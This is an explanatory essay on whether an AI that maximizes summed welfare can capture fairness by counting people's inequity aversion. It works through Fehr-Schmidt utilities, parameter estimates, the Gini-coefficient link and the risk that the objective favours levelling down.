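# Can a welfare-maximizing AI capture fairness by counting people's own aversion to inequity?

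## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Welfare economics ranks policies and outcomes by how well off they leave people. Its main tool is a rule that combines the utilities of everyone affected into a single score, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted maximizing that score as the goal for an AI system. An old objection is that the score can be high even when people's shares are very unequal. One reply is that people themselves dislike inequity, so a complete account of their utilities already includes fairness, and the AI needs no separate principle to protect it.

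Suppose an AI must choose between two options that affect Ann and Ben. In option A, Ann gets 10 and Ben gets 0. In option B, each gets 4. If the AI adds up what people get, it picks A, because A totals 10 and B totals 8.

These figures are payoffs. A payoff is what a person receives, whether money, goods or points in a game, before any feeling about other people's shares. Utility measures how good the whole outcome is for that person, and other people's shares can affect it. In *Social Preferences*, the economists Fehr and Charness (2024) write the utility of a purely self-interested person i as Uᵢ(πᵢ), which depends only on that person's own payoff πᵢ. A person with social preferences has utility Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), which also depends on the payoff of at least one other person j.

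### Welfarism and the information it admits

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen coined the word welfarism. His *Equality of What?* (1979) defines it as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it. A social welfare function combines those utilities into one score. Adding them gives utilitarianism, which Sen treated as a special case of welfarism. Another welfarist rule judges an outcome by the utility of the worst-off person. Applied to Ann and Ben's payoffs, it picks B, because the lowest payoff is 4 in B and 0 in A. The verdict for A therefore comes from adding the utilities, and a welfarist could avoid it by choosing a different social welfare function.

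Sen objected to the sum because even a minute gain in the total outweighs "distributional inequalities of the most blatant kind". Utilitarians can partly answer that goods usually matter less to a person the more of them that person has. If utility were the square root of payoff, A would score about 3.2 and B would score 4, so the sum would favour the equal split. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity". It works when everyone has the same utility function, but people differ. Suppose a disabled person gets half the utility that a "pleasure-wizard" gets from any given income. Maximizing the sum then gives more income to the pleasure-wizard, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less utility from it. For Ann and Ben, each unit of payoff is worth the same to either of them however much they already have, so the declining value of goods gives no reason to choose option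 B.

Welfarism also requires outcomes to be judged using only the utilities in them. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described principles of social judgement in this way, as constraints on the information that may be used. Ben might have 0 because Ann took his share, or because he lost a fair coin toss. If the utilities are the same in both cases, a welfarist must rank them as equally good. Unfairness can therefore affect the score only by changing somebody's utility.

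Some engineers regard this restriction as an advantage. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present designers of automated systems with a theorem that derives welfarism from three requirements on a ranking of at least three outcomes. One outcome must rank above another if everyone is better off in it. The ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how people evaluate those two. And small errors in measuring people's evaluations must not overturn the ranking. Any complete and consistent ranking that meets all three requirements depends only on the individual evaluations, so a designer needs no further information about the outcomes. Hall and colleagues also show that minimizing a measure of inequality instead can leave everyone worse off. They compare an outcome in which one person loses 1 and another loses 2 with an outcome in which each loses 3. The second has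 the lower Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that starts at 0 for equal shares and rises toward 1 as one person holds everything. This example gives designers a reason to check whether people's utilities already reflect a concern for fairness before adding a separate measure of it.

### Why AI objectives take this form

A welfarist AI objective depends on the world only through individuals' utilities, and in practice it is usually their sum. According to the philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the summing for granted, whereas the economist John Harsanyi argued for it. His argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that every individual and a planner rank gambles by expected utility (the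 average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial judge should imagine having the same chance of being any of the people concerned. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small departures from the unanimity condition still produce a rule close to a weighted sum.

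In AI, the planner is the machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for building AI systems that serve the combined preferences of many people, an approach the paper criticizes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify maximizing only weighted sums of utilities, though its method also lets a designer add limits, for example on the harm that any one person may suffer. Convenience is another reason for using a sum. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) concedes that its objective rates a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as highly as a world where everyone has 0.5. It keeps the sum because the alternatives it considers can change sharply with one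 individual's data, which makes them hard to combine with privacy guarantees.

The work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads to the same form by a second route. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles for building beneficial machines: the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The principles do not mention fairness. Russell leaves open how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people. The difficulties he lists as unsolved include malicious preferences, preferences about one's relative position, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

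Existing systems already show something like the preference for totals that picks option A. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models distributed tasks among 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Receiving more tasks counted as greater welfare, and correct answers per unit of cost counted as efficiency. Most favoured group output, which led to severe inequality. Their Gini coefficients ran from about 0.36 to 0.59, compared with 0.18 for random assignment. This suggests that equal shares do not emerge by default, but the experiment is only a loose parallel, since the total measured what the recipients produced rather than how well they fared, and the models date from 2025.

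### The argument in premises

The proposal accepts the welfarist form and changes what goes into it. It runs as follows:

1. People care about inequity, in the sense that gaps between their own payoff and other people's matter to them.
2. A person's utility includes everything that the person cares about.
3. A welfarist objective depends on people's utilities.
4. Therefore a welfarist objective that uses complete utilities responds to inequity, without any separate principle of fairness.

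When the AI adds Ann's and Ben's payoffs, option A scores 10 and option B scores 8. Counting their aversion to inequity leaves B's score at 8, because B has no gap between their payoffs. If the gap of 10 in option A lowers their combined utility by more than 2 units, A's score falls below 8 and the AI picks B. Behavioral economists have formulas for such losses, and the best known is by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.

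Premise 1 has a good deal of empirical support. Fehr and Charness, reviewing three decades of research, conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind rather than being purely self-interested. Social preferences include altruism and the wish to return kindness as well as a dislike of inequity, so the finding is broader than the premise, but Fehr and Charness name inequality aversion as one of the main types.

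Premise 2 is a decision about what to count, which the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser calls incorporation. Everything a person cares about, including moral concerns, goes into the utility that the planner aggregates. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2003) openly adopt this approach in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. Their definition of well-being covers tastes for art, nature or fine wine, and "even tastes for fairness are included". Most of their examples concern punishment and compensation, so applying the definition to shares of a payoff extends it, though in a natural way. Russell defines preferences just as broadly in *Human Compatible*, the book that introduced the three principles, where they are "all-encompassing; they cover everything you might care about". An AI built to that specification would have to count both Ben's dislike of the gap and Ben's wish for a larger share.

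The economist Charles Manski uses premise 2 to argue against Sen, who had called welfarism very restrictive. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, finds this puzzling because the economic concept of utility places no limit on what individuals may value, and some of them may value justice and equity for society as a whole. Manski is right about what utility can include, but Sen's point about information still holds, because equity can affect the score only through somebody's utility.

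Common practice goes against premise 2. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says that normative economics usually sets altruism and jealousy aside so that people's shares don't depend on how much goodwill or malice happens to surround them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think that Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to what they call welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare. They contrast these with all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral concerns. The theorem's mathematics permits either kind, but the proposal needs all-things-considered preferences, or at least a version of them that keeps the dislike of inequity.

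Complete utilities are also hard to obtain in practice. Manski proves that, under certain conditions, people with strong preferences about equity make the same everyday choices as people with none. The main condition is a population so large that no single choice alters the overall distribution. A person who would choose equal shares if put in charge then has no reason to shop or work differently from a selfish neighbour. An AI that follows Russell's third principle and learns from behaviour could observe such choices for years without finding any sign of the preference the proposal relies on. It would need other evidence, such as votes, or experiments in which one person's decision changes what others receive.

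### Satisfied preferences and felt experience

The word "utility" in premise 2 has two common meanings: how far the world matches what a person wants, and how the person's life feels. The economist Ng (1990) called it "preference welfarism" when the score depends on people's preferences, and "welfare welfarism" when it depends on their welfare or happiness.

The two measures often agree, but they differ when Ben does not know what Ann received. Suppose the AI picks option A and Ben never learns of Ann's 10. If utility is felt experience, Ben suffers from having nothing, but the gap does not lower his utility any further. If utility is the satisfaction of preferences, the gap does lower his utility, because he wanted there to be no such gap. The AI could therefore pick A if it measures experience and B if it measures preference satisfaction.

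Kaplow and Shavell's language fits both a preference reading and an experience reading of well-being. Their definition includes anything that individuals value, which suggests preferences, but their example is someone who might "feel better from the knowledge" that vicious criminals get what they deserve, which suggests experience. Harsanyi's theorem supports only the preference reading, since its utilities represent how people rank gambles. A designer who wants the AI to add up feelings needs a further argument that the strength of a feeling matches the strength of the preference.

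### Reacting to unfairness and reacting to it correctly

The numbered argument supports the claim that the objective will react to unfairness, but an objective that is a sum may not. If the gap in option A lowers Ben's welfare by 3 units and Ann's enjoyment of being ahead raises hers by 3, the two effects cancel. The score of A stays at 10, and the AI behaves as though nobody cared about the gap. Manski notes that some people want to widen inequalities in directions they favour, and such preferences would favour A further.

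The claim that the objective will react in the right way and for the right reason is much stronger. Whether it reacts in the right way depends partly on how large a loss people feel from the inequity. A combined loss of 1 unit would lower A's score but still leave A ahead by 9 to 8. Even when the AI picks B, its reason could be that the gap bothers Ann and Ben, or that leaving Ben with nothing is unfair to him. Manski finds a similar contrast in a textbook by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, which discusses the rule that people who are alike in all relevant respects should receive the same treatment. Some economists regard the rule as a consequence of maximizing welfare, while others regard it as an independent principle of justice to weigh against welfare. The proposal can supply fairness only as a consequence of maximizing welfare.

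Kaplow and Shavell accept this. They distinguish sharply between a taste for fairness, which has whatever weight, "if any", people in fact give it, and fairness as a principle for judging policies, which they reject. Kornhauser and other critics dispute their account. Moral philosophers, as Manski observes in an earlier version of the same paper, have commonly argued that a social welfare function should have certain properties regardless of what the members of society think. The two camps disagree about a version of the example in which neither Ann nor Ben minds the gap. The complete utilities are then just the payoffs, and the AI returns to option A. Kaplow and Shavell would see no error in this, but a philosopher who treats fairness as an independent principle could still object that Ben gets 0 when he could have had 4.

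## How inequity-averse utility works and what has been measured

The proposal needs a formula for the utility that Ann and Ben lose from the gap between their payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt proposed one, with two parameters per person, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted to explain why people who turn down unfair offers in two-person bargaining accept very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. Researchers have since estimated the two parameters many times, and their estimates vary a good deal.

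### The formula

For two people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − αᵢ · max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

The formula starts from person i's own payoff, πᵢ. If the other person has more, it subtracts αᵢ for every unit by which i is behind. This is disadvantageous inequity aversion, often read as envy. If i has more, it subtracts βᵢ for every unit by which i is ahead. This is advantageous inequity aversion, often read as guilt. When the payoffs are equal, utility equals payoff.

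Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A person with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone who has less. At a β of 1, the person would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. A β below 0 would mean that the person enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they hardly affect the experiments' results. That reason does not apply to a welfarist objective, which counts Ann's pleasure in being ahead whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

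There is no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 4, the other person must lose at least $1.25.

To apply the formula to Ann and Ben, one needs values for the parameters. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a rough distribution. In it, α is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for another 30 percent, 1 for another 30 percent and 4 for the remaining 10 percent, which averages 0.85. They set β at 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent, which averages 0.315. If Ann and Ben both have the average parameters, their utilities in option A are:

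- Ann: 10 − 0.315 × 10 = 6.85
- Ben: 0 − 0.85 × 10 = −8.5

In option B, each person has a utility of 4. The gap in option A reduces their combined utility by 11.65 units, well over the 2 units needed to bring option A's score below option B's.

With more than two people, each person compares their payoff with everyone else's, and the formula averages the gaps. Suppose Ann has 8, Ben has 0 and a third person, Cara, has 4. Cara loses 0.85 × 4 ÷ 2 = 1.7 units from being behind Ann and 0.315 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.63 units from being ahead of Ben, so her utility is 1.67. The gap of 8 between Ann and Ben does not itself lower her utility. Fehr and Schmidt call this aversion self-centred because people in the model dislike only gaps between their own payoff and other people's.

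The formula also treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where strangers take on randomly assigned roles, but elsewhere people disagree about which inequalities are unfair.

### Evidence from bargaining and markets

Much of the evidence for α comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount.

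Let the sum be 1 and let the responder's share be s, which is less than one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the gap between them is 1 − 2s. Accepting gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest share a responder accepts is a quarter of the money if α is 0.5, a third if α is 1, and four ninths if α is 4. This threshold stays below one half however large α is, so every responder accepts an equal split.

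Experiments fit this pattern. Fehr and Schmidt collected 875 observations from several countries. About 71 percent of the offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers, and rejections became rarer as offers rose. Large stakes made little difference. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent.

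With Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of α, 70 percent of responders would reject an offer of 20 percent, 40 percent would reject an offer of 30 percent, and 10 percent would reject an offer of 40 percent. Fehr and Schmidt chose the distribution to fit ultimatum game results, so the fit does not test the model. The average α is also sensitive to a few people. The 10 percent of people with an α of 4 contribute 0.4 of the average of 0.85. A responder whose smallest acceptable share is s has an α of s/(1 − 2s), which rises steeply as s approaches one half. A responder who insists on 40 percent has an α of 2, and one who insists on 48 percent has an α of 12.

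A better test is whether the same preferences can explain behaviour in other games. In a market experiment in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder. Within about six rounds, competition had pushed offers so high that the responder took nearly everything. The formula predicts this outcome for any values of α and β, because no proposer can prevent the inequality, so each tries to outbid the others and earn more than they do.

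Experiments on public goods, in which contributing money helps the group but costs the contributor, show a similar contrast. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment that let subjects pay to punish one another, about 80 percent contributed everything. Inequity-averse people can therefore look selfish when they cannot change the distribution, which is also Manski's point about everyday choices.

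### Other accounts of what people compare

In a rival model that Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published in 2000, as Fehr and Charness describe it, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff, a person is most satisfied with an equal share, which is 1/n in a group of n people. Cara's 4 is exactly one third of the total of 12, so she loses nothing, even though Ann has twice as much as she does and Ben has nothing. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, she loses 2.33 units. With only two people the models behave much alike, but doubling both payoffs doubles the gap used in the Fehr-Schmidt formula and leaves the shares used in the Bolton-Ockenfels model unchanged.

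Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) proposed that people care about the total payoff and about the person who has least. Their formula is

Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · πᵢ + λ · [δ · (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) · (total payoff)]

Here λ is the weight a person gives to the group rather than to their own payoff, and δ is the weight given to the worst-off person rather than to the total. If both weights are one half, Ben's utility is 2.5 in option A and 5 in option B, so he still prefers B. But Ann's 10 raises his utility in option A, whereas in the Fehr-Schmidt formula it lowers his utility to −8.5.

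Charness and Rabin tested these ideas on about 220 undergraduates. In one task, 69 percent chose 400 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each. Anyone with a positive α should have chosen the equal payoffs. Fehr and Charness note that this choice cost nothing, so a selfish person could have made it too. But in another task, half the subjects accepted 375 instead of 400 so that the other person would get 750 instead of 400. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached similar conclusions with students of economics and business. In later experiments, people outside economics gave equality considerably more weight, so the students' choices may not be typical.

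Rabin had already proposed a model in 1993 in which intentions matter. As Fehr and Schmidt explain it, people want to reward those who mean to treat them fairly and punish those who mean to harm them. A responder might reject 20 percent from a proposer who could have offered half, but accept it from one who couldn't have offered more. The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives the responder the same utility in both cases. Rabin's model can assign them different utilities, but it covers only two-person games, and its utilities depend on what people believe about each other's motives. An AI that used it would need to know how much Ann and Ben each received and why Ben thinks he received less.

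### Estimates of α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence on the size of the parameters. It combines 289 estimates from 40 articles, all obtained by fitting the Fehr-Schmidt formula, or an extension of it, to experimental choices, and gives more weight to more precise estimates. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The mean β was 0.331, with a 95 percent interval of 0.266 to 0.396. Correcting for possible publication bias changed the means to about 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β, both still clearly above zero.

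The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and the unweighted median was only 0.12. A negative α means a person who is behind still places a positive value on the other person's payoff. For β, 21 of 144 estimates were zero or negative. The data also give little support to the assumption that α is at least as large as β, since β equaled or exceeded α in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates.

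Estimates of α and β depend heavily on the type of experiment. In strategic games such as the ultimatum game, each person's payoff depends on what others do, while in individual choice tasks one person picks how to divide money. Nunnari and Pozzi estimate that the average α is about 0.83 in games and 0.24 in individual choices, and that the average β is about 0.23 in games and 0.37 in individual choices. The table shows what each set of values implies for option A.

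| Source of the parameters | α | β | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt distribution, 1999 | 0.85 | 0.315 | 6.85 | −8.5 |
| Meta-analysis, all tasks | 0.47 | 0.33 | 6.7 | −4.7 |
| Meta-analysis, games | 0.83 | 0.23 | 7.7 | −8.3 |
| Meta-analysis, individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 | 6.3 | −2.4 |

Ben's loss from the same gap is more than three times as large with parameters from games as with parameters from individual choices. Fehr and Charness suggest that simple division tasks measure preferences more cleanly, because people in strategic games tend to see each other as opponents. If so, an AI that divides goods between people who are not bargaining with each other would have reason to use the lower α.

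### How many people are averse to inequity

An average may also fail to describe any one person, so several research teams have sorted people into types by how they divide money when they have more than others and when they have less.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, studied 174 Swiss university students. Each student made 117 choices between two divisions of money and repeated them three months later. In some of the choices, the other person had first acted kindly or unkindly. The researchers did not define the types in advance but let a statistical model find groups with similar preferences. It found three:

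- About 40 percent were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind.
- About 50 percent were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- About 10 percent disliked being behind. They would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who had more, but would pay nothing significant to help someone who had less.

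No group was purely selfish, and no group disliked both being ahead and being behind. Intentions mattered less than the distribution. On average, a student who was ahead would pay 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind.

Results differ in the general population. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, and also let the data determine the groups. Across four data sets, 45 to 53 percent of people were inequality averse, 30 to 42 percent were altruistic and 10 to 24 percent were predominantly selfish.

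Fehr and Charness compile results from a test in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division and various unequal ones. The figures below are the percentages of each sample that the test classified as each type.

| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, five samples | 7–12 | 28–50 | 2–10 | 29–58 |
| Denmark, 885 people | 23 | 47 | 9 | 20 |
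| United States, 1,000 people | 42 | 28 | 8 | 17 |
| Germany, 2,794 people | 65 | 13 | 14 | 5 |

In the three population samples, between 5 and 20 percent of people showed no sign of caring about the other person's payoff. A larger share do not mind being behind, because altruists do not mind it either. The altruistic and selfish types together make up about 67 percent of the Danish sample, 44 percent of the American one and 18 percent of the German one. If Ben belongs to either type, the gap in option A does not lower his utility. Ann may still dislike being ahead if she is altruistic or inequality averse.

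These shares depend partly on the method. A study that grouped people by the similarity of their choices classed 37 percent of a Danish sample as inequality averse, compared with 23 percent in the table. In the table, students are much less often inequality averse, but Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis found no significant difference between students and other people in the average α or β. Only about a quarter of the studies in the meta-analysis included non-students, which may be too few to detect a difference.

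### From choices to welfare

A formula that describes someone's choices well may not measure how well off that person is. A responder might reject a low offer out of envy, to punish the proposer, or because accepting it seems wrong, and all three motives can produce the same α. Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that in strategic games α probably captures both a concern for equity and a wish to reciprocate, which would help explain why it is so much higher there. They suggest that β may be higher in individual choices partly because people care about their image when they alone are responsible for the outcome.

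How much this matters depends on what the AI is supposed to maximize. If utility is the satisfaction of preferences, a wish to punish counts like any other preference, although Ben has no reason to punish Ann for a division the AI chose. If utility is felt experience, an α that includes the wish to punish may overstate how bad Ben feels about having less.

A utility of −8.5 also implies that Ben would be indifferent between option A and an outcome in which he and Ann each lose 8.5. The experiments do not show that people would accept losses that large to avoid inequality. The figure follows from Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that each further unit of inequality reduces a person's utility by the same amount. They adopted this assumption for simplicity and concede that it may not be fully realistic.

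We also cannot tell from Ben's choices how his utility compares with Ann's. Doubling every term in his formula would leave all his choices unchanged but double his influence on the sum. To compare his −8.5 with Ann's 6.85, we have to assume separately that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both of them.

Some evidence about feelings does not rely on choices. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald of roughly 10,000 people in Britain. For each person, Clark and Oswald calculated a comparison wage, which is what someone with similar characteristics would be expected to earn. Among people with the same income, those with a higher comparison wage were less satisfied with their jobs. This supports the idea that being behind makes people feel worse, but job satisfaction scores cannot be converted directly into a value for α.

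## What the sum of inequity-averse utilities rewards

With the average parameters that Fehr and Schmidt suggested, Ann's utility in option A is 6.85 and Ben's is −8.5, for a sum of −1.65. The sum in option B is 8. An AI that maximizes the sum of utilities now picks B, although nobody has given it a principle of fairness. A short formula describes the same effect in larger groups. It also shows that a strong enough aversion to inequity gives the AI a reason to destroy what the richest person has, even when nobody else receives any of it.

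### From individual aversion to the Gini coefficient

*Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index* (Schmidt and Wichardt, 2018) adds up Fehr-Schmidt utilities across a whole society, assuming everyone has the same α and β. The result depends only on average income, the Gini coefficient and the sum α + β.

The derivation is easiest to follow pair by pair. Take any two of the n people and call the gap between their payoffs d. The person who is behind loses α·d/(n − 1), and the person who is ahead loses β·d/(n − 1), because the formula averages each person's gaps over the other n − 1 people. Together the two lose (α + β)·d/(n − 1). If D is the total of the gaps over all pairs and μ is the mean payoff, then

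Total utility = nμ − (α + β) · D/(n − 1)

The Gini coefficient G equals D divided by n²μ. Putting n²μG in place of D and dividing by n gives

Average utility = μ · [1 − (α + β) · n/(n − 1) · G]

In option A the mean payoff is 5, G is 0.5 and n/(n − 1) is 2. With α + β at 1.165, average utility is 5 × (1 − 1.165) = −0.825, which is half the sum of −1.65. In a large population n/(n − 1) is close to 1 and can be ignored. A country with a Gini coefficient of 0.4 then scores the same as a perfectly equal country with 53 percent of its average income.

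Sen had already proposed μ(1 − G) as a measure of welfare in the 1970s. In a large population, Sen's measure is the case where α + β equals 1. Schmidt and Wichardt present their derivation as the theoretical basis that it had lacked.

They also rewrite the score as a weighted total of payoffs, in which each person's weight depends on their rank. In the sum of utilities, the weights are 1 + α + β for the poorest person, 1 for the median person and 1 − α − β for the richest. For Ben, Cara and Ann, with payoffs of 0, 4 and 8, the weights are 2.165, 1 and −0.165, and the sum is 2.68. Moving a small amount from the richest person to the poorest raises the sum by 2(α + β) per unit. This preference for equal shares does not depend on goods mattering less to people who have more of them, the utilitarian defence that Sen called serendipity.

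Even mild aversion can change the AI's choice between A and B. Option A scores 10 × (1 − α − β), so the AI chooses B whenever α + β is above 0.2.

Schmidt and Wichardt justify assuming that everyone has the same α and β by appealing to Harsanyi's impartial judge, who does not yet know what position in society they will have. According to Harsanyi, people's preferences converge in that situation. But the proposal was supposed to use Ann's and Ben's actual preferences. If the AI uses the parameters they would have behind a veil of ignorance, some of the fairness in the score comes from the veil rather than from their own aversion to inequity.

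With people's actual parameters, the simple link to the Gini coefficient disappears, though the sum can still be calculated. In the two-person case, the AI's choice depends on Ann's β plus Ben's α, since Ann is ahead and Ben is behind. If Ann and Ben were drawn at random from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, this figure would exceed 0.2 in 91 percent of pairs. In the other 9 percent, Ann feels no guilt and Ben feels no envy, so the AI goes back to option A.

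### When the sum favours destroying goods

Suppose the richest person in a group receives one more unit. That person gains 1 and loses β, because the lead over everyone else has grown by one unit. Each of the other n − 1 people falls one unit further behind and loses α/(n − 1), which comes to α for all of them together. The sum therefore changes by

1 − α − β

whatever the size of the group. If α + β is above 1, the extra unit lowers the sum, and an AI that maximizes the sum gains by destroying it. This is levelling down, which makes an outcome more equal by making some people worse off in payoff and nobody better off.

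When α + β is 1.165, each unit that Ann has in option A lowers the sum by 0.165. If neither Ann nor Ben gets anything, the sum is 0, so the AI ranks that outcome above option A. It would not choose that outcome if option B were available, or if it could give Ann and Ben 5 each, which scores 10. The danger is with goods that cannot be shared. If the 10 is a medical treatment that works for Ann but not for Ben, the AI may only be able to provide it or withhold it, and would then withhold it.

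Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is less than 1 means Ann would never agree to the destruction, but the total can still favour it because the AI also counts Ben's relief. Deleting the envy term from people's utilities would solve the problem, because β alone is below 1, but doing so raises other difficulties.

In a large population, the weights are negative for about the richest 7 percent of people when α + β is 1.165, and for about the richest 20 percent when it is 1.65. It takes much more inequality for the sum to rank an entire society below one in which nobody has anything. With α + β at 1.165, the Gini coefficient would have to exceed 0.86.

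### Estimates on either side of the threshold

The newest systematic estimates of α + β are below 1. The mean estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis add up to 0.80, or 0.74 after correction for publication bias. The upper ends of the two 95 percent intervals add up to only 1.04. But the sum depends on the type of experiment, and some well-known calibrations are well above 1. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) estimated both parameters for each subject and reported averages of 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β.

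| Source of the parameters | α + β | Score of option A | Effect on the sum of one more unit for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues, 2011 | 1.65 | −6.5 | −0.65 |
| Fehr-Schmidt distribution, 1999 | 1.165 | −1.65 | −0.165 |
| Meta-analysis, games | 1.06 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| Meta-analysis, all tasks | 0.80 | 2.0 | +0.20 |
| Meta-analysis, corrected for bias | 0.74 | 2.6 | +0.26 |
| Meta-analysis, individual choices | 0.61 | 3.9 | +0.39 |

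The AI prefers option B, at 8, in every row. It prefers "nobody gets anything" to option A only in the first three. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, theorists have used the Fehr-Schmidt and Blanco distributions as benchmarks when working out policy recommendations. A designer who used either one would get an AI that levels down.

Even with an average below 1, levelling down can still raise the sum in particular cases. In the Fehr-Schmidt distribution, Ann's β plus Ben's α exceeds 1 in 43 percent of randomly drawn pairs. In larger groups, levelling down raises the sum when the richest person's β plus the average α of everyone else exceeds 1. If the others' average α is 0.85, the AI would destroy a unit of the richest person's wealth if that person felt some guilt about being ahead (a β of 0.25), but not if they felt none.

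The threshold also depends on the assumption that each further unit of inequality hurts as much as the last. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, in work that Nunnari and Pozzi describe, dropped this assumption and found that, for one of the two kinds of gap, the loss grew more slowly as the gap widened. Destroying a unit would then help less when the gap is large than when it is small. Schmidt and Wichardt warn against taking the exact form of their measure too seriously. They point out that the Fehr-Schmidt formula was meant to explain patterns in individual behaviour, not to be added up across people.

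### Pareto in payoffs and in utilities

The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Whether levelling down violates the principle depends on what "better off" means. In option A, Ann gets 10 and Ben gets 0. If "better off" means having a higher payoff, option A is better for Ann and no worse for Ben than the outcome in which nobody gets anything, so an AI that ranks option A lower violates the principle.

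The AI does not violate the Pareto principle in utilities when it takes away Ann's 10. Her utility falls from 6.85 to 0 and Ben's rises from −8.5 to 0, and the principle does not rank outcomes when one person loses and another gains. Maximizing a sum of utilities can never violate the principle, because the sum rises whenever someone's utility rises and nobody's falls. This is an advantage over minimizing the Gini coefficient directly. In Hall and colleagues' example, the sum of inequity-averse utilities is higher with unequal losses of 1 and 2 than with equal losses of 3, and both people are better off with the unequal losses.

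The violation in payoffs can be more severe than the treatment example suggests. Suppose Ann has 10 and Ben has 1. With the parameters from Blanco and colleagues, Ann's utility is 5.77 and Ben's is −9.62, for a sum of −3.85. The AI would instead leave both with nothing, because that sum is 0, even though each would have less. Ben's supposed preference for having nothing resembles the rejection of small offers in the ultimatum game, but Ann, unlike a proposer, did not choose the division.

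Surveys suggest people disagree about whether a gain for one person is fair if it increases inequality. In questionnaires Erik Schokkaert published in 1999, about 60 percent of respondents considered it fair to give more to only one person even though this increased inequality, and support fell as the inequality grew. James Konow reported in 2001 that up to 80 percent of respondents considered it unfair to increase two people's resources by unequal amounts, though the share was much lower with other wordings. Neither survey included a question about whether people would destroy something one person already had.

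### Comparison groups, time and the scale of utility

The score also depends on who compares themselves with whom. Suppose two people in one town have 10 each and two people in another town have 0 each. If all four compare themselves with one another, the Fehr-Schmidt parameters give a sum of about 4.5. If they compare themselves only with their neighbours, nobody sees a gap, and the same distribution gives a sum of 20. An AI would therefore need to know people's comparison groups, and it would give no weight to inequality between the towns if the two populations never thought about each other.

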